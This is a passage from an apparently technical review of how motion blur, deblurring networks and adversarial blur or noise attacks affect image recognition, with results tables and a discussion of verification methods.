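| Patch-NetVLAD | FFTFormer | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Patch-NetVLAD | GShift-Net | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Deblurring produced its large gains on extreme blur. Averaging 60 frames simulates an exposure of a quarter of a second, during which the car travelled about 3 metres. Averaging ten frames simulates an exposure of 1/24 second, which is still longer than a camera filming at 30 frames a second can use. With ten frames, DeblurGAN-v2 changed the scores of the nine methods by at most 0.03, and two of them got worse.

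GShift-Net, the only one of the three that uses neighbouring frames, raised CosPlace's score the most at 240 frames but hardly helped at 120. Ismagilov and colleagues suggest that other frames may become useful once a single frame has lost nearly all its context.

They also tried deblurring only the pictures that a simple sharpness test flagged as badly blurred. On a mixture of sharp and heavily blurred pictures from the same route, CosPlace scored 0.97 this way, the same as when they deblurred every picture, compared with 0.93 without deblurring. The average time per picture fell from 38 to 27 milliseconds.

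Object detection seems to benefit more. *Multi-scale Frequency Enhancement Network for Blind Image Deblurring* (2024) introduces a deblurring network and tests it with the detector YOLOv8 on 634 GoPro images. The paper reports that average precision improved by 27.5% over four classes, with gains ranging from 18.8% for handbags to 36.9% for potted plants. GoPro is also the usual training set for deblurring networks, so the gains may be smaller on other images.

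The results for classification are less encouraging. Ismagilov and colleagues describe an earlier study of indoor scenes in which discarding blurred frames improved recognition but deblurring them did not. *Moment-Reenacting* (2026) combines a blurred frame with a rolling-shutter frame and reports better depth estimates and object labels after restoration. It supports this with example pictures, which can't show how often restoration makes a result worse.

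### Why a better picture can be harder to recognise

FFTFormer restores pictures more accurately than DeblurGAN-v2 on three standard datasets, but it was less helpful for place recognition. Ismagilov and colleagues suspect that differences in training data are the cause. Image quality and recognition accuracy can also diverge because they are sensitive to different errors.

PSNR measures only the size of pixel errors, but a recogniser's output also depends on their pattern. Suppose its score for the correct class depends on 10,000 pixels, and each brightness level of error in a pixel raises or lowers the score by 0.001. Blur leaves an error of 20 levels in every pixel, but half the errors raise the score and half lower it, so they cancel. Deblurring reduces every error to 5 levels, but 6,000 of them lower the score and 4,000 raise it. The score falls by 2,000 × 5 × 0.001 = 10, even though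 PSNR has risen by 12 dB.

Restoration errors can line up like this because they follow patterns. Ringing appears along the edges of objects, and a network may add the same kind of false texture across a picture. A recogniser trained on sharp photographs has not learned to ignore these errors.

Deblurring can also hurt recognition of pictures that are already sharp. In the table, GShift-Net lowered Patch-NetVLAD's score on such pictures from 0.88 to 0.78. A system that deblurs every frame could therefore lose accuracy on most frames to improve results on the few that are blurred.

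### ABBA after deblurring

Guo and colleagues tested whether deblurring stops their attack, ABBA, which tunes blur to fool an image classifier. They blurred pictures to fool Inception-v3, passed them through DeblurGAN-v2, and classified the results. They then retrained DeblurGAN-v2 on pictures that ABBA had blurred and repeated the test.

The equal-weight version of ABBA served as the comparison. It is only a rough substitute for ordinary motion blur, because the attack still tuned the motion paths. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

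| Blur and classifier | No deblurring | DeblurGAN-v2 | Retrained DeblurGAN-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, Inception-v3 | 65.3 | 31.4 | 22.9 |
| ABBA, Inception-v4 | 31.1 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| ABBA, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 30.0 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| Equal weights, Inception-v3 | 36.4 | 15.2 | 26.4 |
| Equal weights, Inception-v4 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 18.1 |
| Equal weights, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 18.5 | 4.7 | 13.7 |

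On Inception-v3, the original DeblurGAN-v2 cut ABBA's success rate from 65.3% to 31.4%, a relative reduction of 52%, compared with 58% for equal-weight blur. The gap was wider on the two classifiers that the attack had not targeted, where the relative reductions were 22% and 39% for ABBA and 52% and 75% for equal-weight blur.

Guo and colleagues also varied the size of the blur, from 15 to 35 weights. They found that as the number of weights increased, DeblurGAN-v2 became steadily less effective against ABBA, but it usually still removed more than half of the successful attacks that used equal-weight blur. The difference between the two kinds of blur was much smaller with the older DeblurGAN.

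Retraining raised the reduction for ABBA on Inception-v3 from 52% to 65%, but lowered the reduction for equal-weight blur from 58% to 27%. The retrained network had learned to undo ABBA's unequal weights and become worse at undoing equal ones. If all mistakes matter equally, the retrained network is the better choice for Inception-v3 only when ABBA produced more than 57% of the blurred pictures, and nearly all the blur in a real camera's frames is accidental.

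Training on both kinds of blur might avoid this trade-off. Gao and colleagues found that a deblurring network can learn several datasets at once if it first trains on varied synthetic blur, but they did not include adversarial blur.

Guo and colleagues also give no accuracy for sharp pictures after DeblurGAN-v2, so these tests don't show how deblurring affects accuracy when there is no attack. More importantly, the attacker did not know about the deblurring network. ABBA tuned its blur to fool Inception-v3 without deblurring, so even the 22.9% success rate comes from an attack that was not tuned against the system with deblurring. Wu and colleagues' attack on action recognition remained effective after deblurring, and it appears from their description that it was not tuned against deblurring either.

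### The adaptive attack

An attacker who knows about the deblurring network can treat it and the recogniser as one model. Let b(θ) be the frame with blur settings θ, R the deblurring network, f the recogniser and L its loss for the correct label. The two attackers then solve different problems:

unaware attacker: maximise L( f( b(θ) ) )

adaptive attacker: maximise L( f( R( b(θ) ) ) )

A deblurring network is made of the same differentiable operations as a classifier, so the attacker can calculate a gradient through both of them with the chain rule:

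effect on the loss = (effect of the restored frame on the loss) × (effect of the blurred frame on the restored one) × (effect of θ on the blurred frame)

The middle factor can reverse the best direction of attack. Suppose a small change to θ brightens a pixel by 2 levels, and each level raises the loss by 0.1. Without deblurring, the change raises the loss by 0.2. If the deblurring network darkens its output by half a level for each level added to its input, the same change lowers the loss by 0.1. The unaware attacker would make this change and help the defender, while the adaptive attacker would change θ in the opposite direction.

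An adaptive attacker can also exploit how a deblurring network fills in lost detail, for example by searching for a blur that makes the network restore an 8 as a 3.

Some deblurring methods, such as blind deconvolution with hundreds of steps and fixed thresholds, are hard to differentiate, but this offers limited protection. The most effective attack on Zhang, Mao and colleagues' motion-consistency defence calculated gradients as if the defence had left the video unchanged. Other attacks don't need gradients. Poltergeist searches over four numbers using only the detector's outputs, so the same search would work with a deblurring network in front of the detector, provided the attacker had access to the outputs of the defended system or a close copy of it.

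Selective deblurring gives the attacker another target, because a blurred frame that passes the sharpness test is not deblurred. Ismagilov and colleagues measured sharpness by the variance of the Laplacian, a filter that responds to sudden changes in brightness. They classed pictures below 50 as badly blurred on one route and below 200 on the others. With the usual 3×3 filter, independent noise with a standard deviation of σ brightness levels adds about 20σ² to the variance. Noise of 1.6 levels would therefore pass the lower threshold, and noise of 3.2 levels the higher one. An attacker who edits the frames could easily add that much without anyone seeing it.

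### A white-box test of blur removal

No published attack appears to tune motion blur against a deblurring network and a video recogniser together. The closest test uses small still images. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a defence that estimates the attacker's blur kernel and the clean image together, and tests each defended system with white-box attacks.

Their defence is a form of blind deconvolution with a diffusion model as the prior. It looks for the picture x and kernel k that minimise

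‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁ ‖k − k₀‖² + λ₂ ‖y − k * x‖²

Here y is the attacked picture, D is the diffusion model's denoiser, and k₀ is the no-blur kernel. The first term is small if the denoiser can recover x after noise is added to it, which suggests that x is a plausible picture. The second keeps the kernel close to no blur, so the method changes clean pictures very little. The third requires the estimated picture, when blurred again, to match the attacked one. The method starts from the attacked picture and the no-blur kernel, then adjusts the two in turn for 500 steps.

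The attack began with a 5×5 box blur, in which all 25 weights are 0.04, and could change each weight by up to 0.025. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. In adversarial training, the classifier is trained on attacked pictures. DiffPure and LM are diffusion methods designed to remove added noise.

| Defence | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
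|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 57.4 | 96.7 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.5 | 61.7 | 78.3 | 20.1 |
| DiffPure | 89.3 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 59.4 |
| LM | 93.2 | 53.3 | 85.0 | 60.2 |
| NAPPure | 94.5 | 86.9 | 91.9 | 66.4 |

Modelling the blur explicitly helped a great deal on traffic signs and lowered accuracy on clean signs by less than a point. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it beat LM by only 6 points. Nan and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that signs depend on clear outlines.

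This is the best evidence that removing blur can withstand an attacker who knows about the defence, but the test favoured the defence in several ways. The defence was given the form of the attack in advance, a blur that applies one small kernel to the whole picture. When it also had to allow for noise, patches and distortion, its accuracy fell to 76.2% on the signs and 60.5% on CIFAR-10. ABBA and ABA break the single-kernel assumption. A 5×5 box also spreads light in every direction, so it is not motion blur.

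Nan and colleagues give no accuracy for the plain box blur, so readers cannot separate the effect of the blur from that of tuning it. It is also difficult to attack through 500 steps that involve random noise, and a weak attack would overstate how well the defence works. The 500 steps would be far too slow for live video.

### Noise that steers a deblurring network

An attacker who can edit the frames can add noise as well as blur. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022) showed that faint noise can ruin a deblurring network's output or make it show something else. They had white-box access to the four networks they attacked. Two of these, DeblurGAN-v2 and MPRNet, deblur an image without being given the blur kernel. The other two are given the true kernel. One performs Wiener deconvolution on learned features, and the other improves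 its estimate of the image step by step through learned gradient descent.

The first attack searched for noise that changes the restored picture as much as possible. The table gives PSNR in decibels for photographs of faces, with noise of at most 4, 8 or 12 brightness levels per pixel.

| Network | No attack | 4 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeblurGAN-v2 | 27.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
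| MPRNet | 26.8 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Deep Wiener network | 22.9 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Learned gradient descent | 27.0 | 24.1 | 22.7 | 21.4 |

Changing the input by only 4 brightness levels raised DeblurGAN-v2's typical error from 11 to 133 levels, so the deblurring network amplified the attack more than thirtyfold. A recogniser that could cope with noise of 4 levels would then receive a picture with almost nothing left of the original.

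The second attack aimed for a specific output. With noise of 4 levels, the two networks that work without a kernel turned a blurred woman into a baby and an elephant into a tiger. More practically, Gandikota and colleagues changed a restored speed limit sign from 30 to 90 without changing the rest of the picture, again with 4 levels on those two networks. The deep Wiener network needed 12 levels, and learned gradient descent barely showed the false number even at that level.

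The networks that use a kernel were easier to steer when the blur was heavier, because heavy blur leaves fainter patterns, and restoring them amplifies the attacker's noise as well as ordinary noise.

Both of the more resistant networks were trained on noisy pictures, while DeblurGAN-v2 and MPRNet were trained only on clean ones. Training with noise was evidently not enough to protect a network, since the first attack still ruined the deep Wiener network's output. The gradient descent network may also be less robust than it looks, because Gandikota and colleagues saved computing time by designing the attack on a version with 10 steps and testing it on one with 50.

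This noise attack and ABBA have different requirements, but an attacker could combine them. The blur would remove the original detail and trigger the deblurring, and the noise would then determine what the network generates to replace that detail.

Newer designs have the same weakness. In *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023) attacked Restormer, NAFNet and a related network on GoPro pictures with noise of up to about 8 levels. Restormer's output showed severe ringing, and NAFNet's had strong grid patterns and false colours, so both would give a recogniser edges that were not in the scene.

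Agnihotri and colleagues then retrained the networks with adversarial noise added to half of the pictures in each training batch. This made Restormer much more robust and helped the other two less. All three also became worse at deblurring unattacked pictures, with PSNR falling from 32.0 to 30.3 dB for Restormer and from 32.9 to 29.9 dB for NAFNet, which doubles NAFNet's squared error.

Later work on haze removal suggests that networks can be made robust with a smaller loss of quality on clean pictures. *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025) describes networks that lost at least 1 dB, and up to 2.84 dB, when an attacker changed a single pixel. Fine-tuning on attacked pictures made them more robust with only a small loss on clean ones. Haze leaves more fine detail than a long blur does, so deblurring networks may be harder to protect.

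Deblurring can be part of a defence against adversarial noise. The method in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) smooths a picture to weaken the noise, then restores the detail with a diffusion model fine-tuned to undo the smoothing. Against adversarial blur, the smoothing would remove even more detail from a picture that is already blurred.

### Training the recogniser on blur

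A recogniser that can handle blurred frames doesn't need a deblurring network, so the system has one less target for attackers and one less source of delay. *SSMB* (2026) makes this argument for keypoint detectors, which find distinctive points that software can match between pictures. It describes an earlier real-time detector, BALF, which was trained on pairs of sharp and blurred pictures to find the same points in the blurred picture that were visible in the sharp one.

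Pictures blurred by ABBA can also serve as training data. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Inception-ResNet-v2 on 1.1 million clean pictures and another on 1.3 million pictures, 0.2 million of which ABBA had blurred. On the motion-blurred part of ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, the error rate was 73.0% for the first version and 53.2% for the second.

Some of that gain may come from the extra pictures, since the second version had 18% more of them. A fair control would add 0.2 million sharp pictures, and a second control would add 0.2 million with ordinary blur. Without the second control, it is unclear whether blur chosen by an attacker improves the classifier in any way that ordinary blur would not. Sayed and Brostow had recovered about half of an object detector's losses with ordinary blur alone.

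ImageNet-C also contains no attacks. Guo and colleagues did not report how the retrained classifier performed against a new ABBA attack or on sharp pictures. Nan and colleagues' table gives some idea of both. On traffic signs, training on the attack raised accuracy under attack by 4 points and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 6. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 11 points and the loss was 18. NAPPure did much better on both measures, but it takes hundreds of steps per picture, while the trained classifier takes one.

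### Proving robustness to a family of kernels

All these tests show only that a particular attack failed. Formal verification can prove that no blur in a defined family changes the label of a given picture. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, do this with kernels that depend on a single number z:

K(z) = (1 − z) × no-blur kernel + z × full blur kernel, for z from 0 to 1

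For a three-pixel diagonal blur, the weight at the centre is 1 − 2z/3 and the two beside it are z/3 each. Convolution is linear, so the blurred picture is

x + z (P * x − x)

where P is the full blur kernel. As z increases, every pixel moves in a straight line from its sharp value to its blurred one. Brückner and Lomuscio add this formula to the front of the classifier as an extra layer whose only input is z. A standard verifier then calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, it divides the interval for z into smaller pieces and checks each one.

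Sharing one number, z, keeps the ranges narrow. Suppose three pixels along the blur have brightness 20, 100 and 60. As z goes from 0 to 1, the middle pixel falls from 100 to the average of the three, 60. An earlier method is designed to cover every possible 3×3 kernel at once, so it allows that pixel any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood, independently of the other pixels. This includes many pictures that no blur could produce. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran the earlier method on their test networks, it verified none of the pictures.

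Their own method worked on networks as large as ResNet-18, a classifier with 11.7 million parameters, which was tested on CIFAR-10 pictures 32 pixels wide. The other networks were smaller, including a group of handwritten-digit classifiers with 2 to 6 layers of 256 units. The table shows for how many pictures the method proved that no blur up to full strength changes the label.

| Network | Blur size | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal, 45° | Diagonal, 135° |
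|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit networks, 45 pictures | 3 pixels | 44 | 44 | 44 | 42 |
| Digit networks, 45 pictures | 9 pixels | 26 | 36 | 16 | 13 |
| ResNet-18, 50 pictures | 3 pixels | 42 | 42 | 40 | 35 |
| ResNet-18, 50 pictures | 9 pixels | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

For each of the remaining pictures, the verifier found a blur that changes the label, so it left no case undecided. With the 9-pixel blurs, verifying ResNet-18 took about three to four and a half minutes per picture. That is practical for testing a network before release but not for checking frames as they arrive.

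The guarantee applies to only one picture, one direction and one blur size at a time. Lowering z mixes in more of the sharp picture, as if the camera had stayed still for part of the exposure, rather than shortening the blur. The same method would work for ABBA's unequal weights along a fixed path, since the blurred picture is also linear in those weights, but each weight adds a variable and makes the search harder. The blurred picture is not linear in changes to the path, so those would need another approach.

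Verification could in principle also cover a deblurring network, because the extra layer can go in front of any network. But the verifier would then have to calculate ranges through the deblurring network too, and those ranges would widen quickly because such networks tend to amplify small changes.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) takes the simpler approach of trying every possibility. A square box blur has a whole number of pixels on each side, so a 224×224-pixel picture has only 223 possible box blurs, from 2×2 upwards. A tester can try all of them on a recogniser of any size, with or without a deblurring network. This approach doesn't extend to an attacker who controls the weights, because even if ABBA's 15 weights could change only in steps of one tenth, a single path would have about 2 million combinations.
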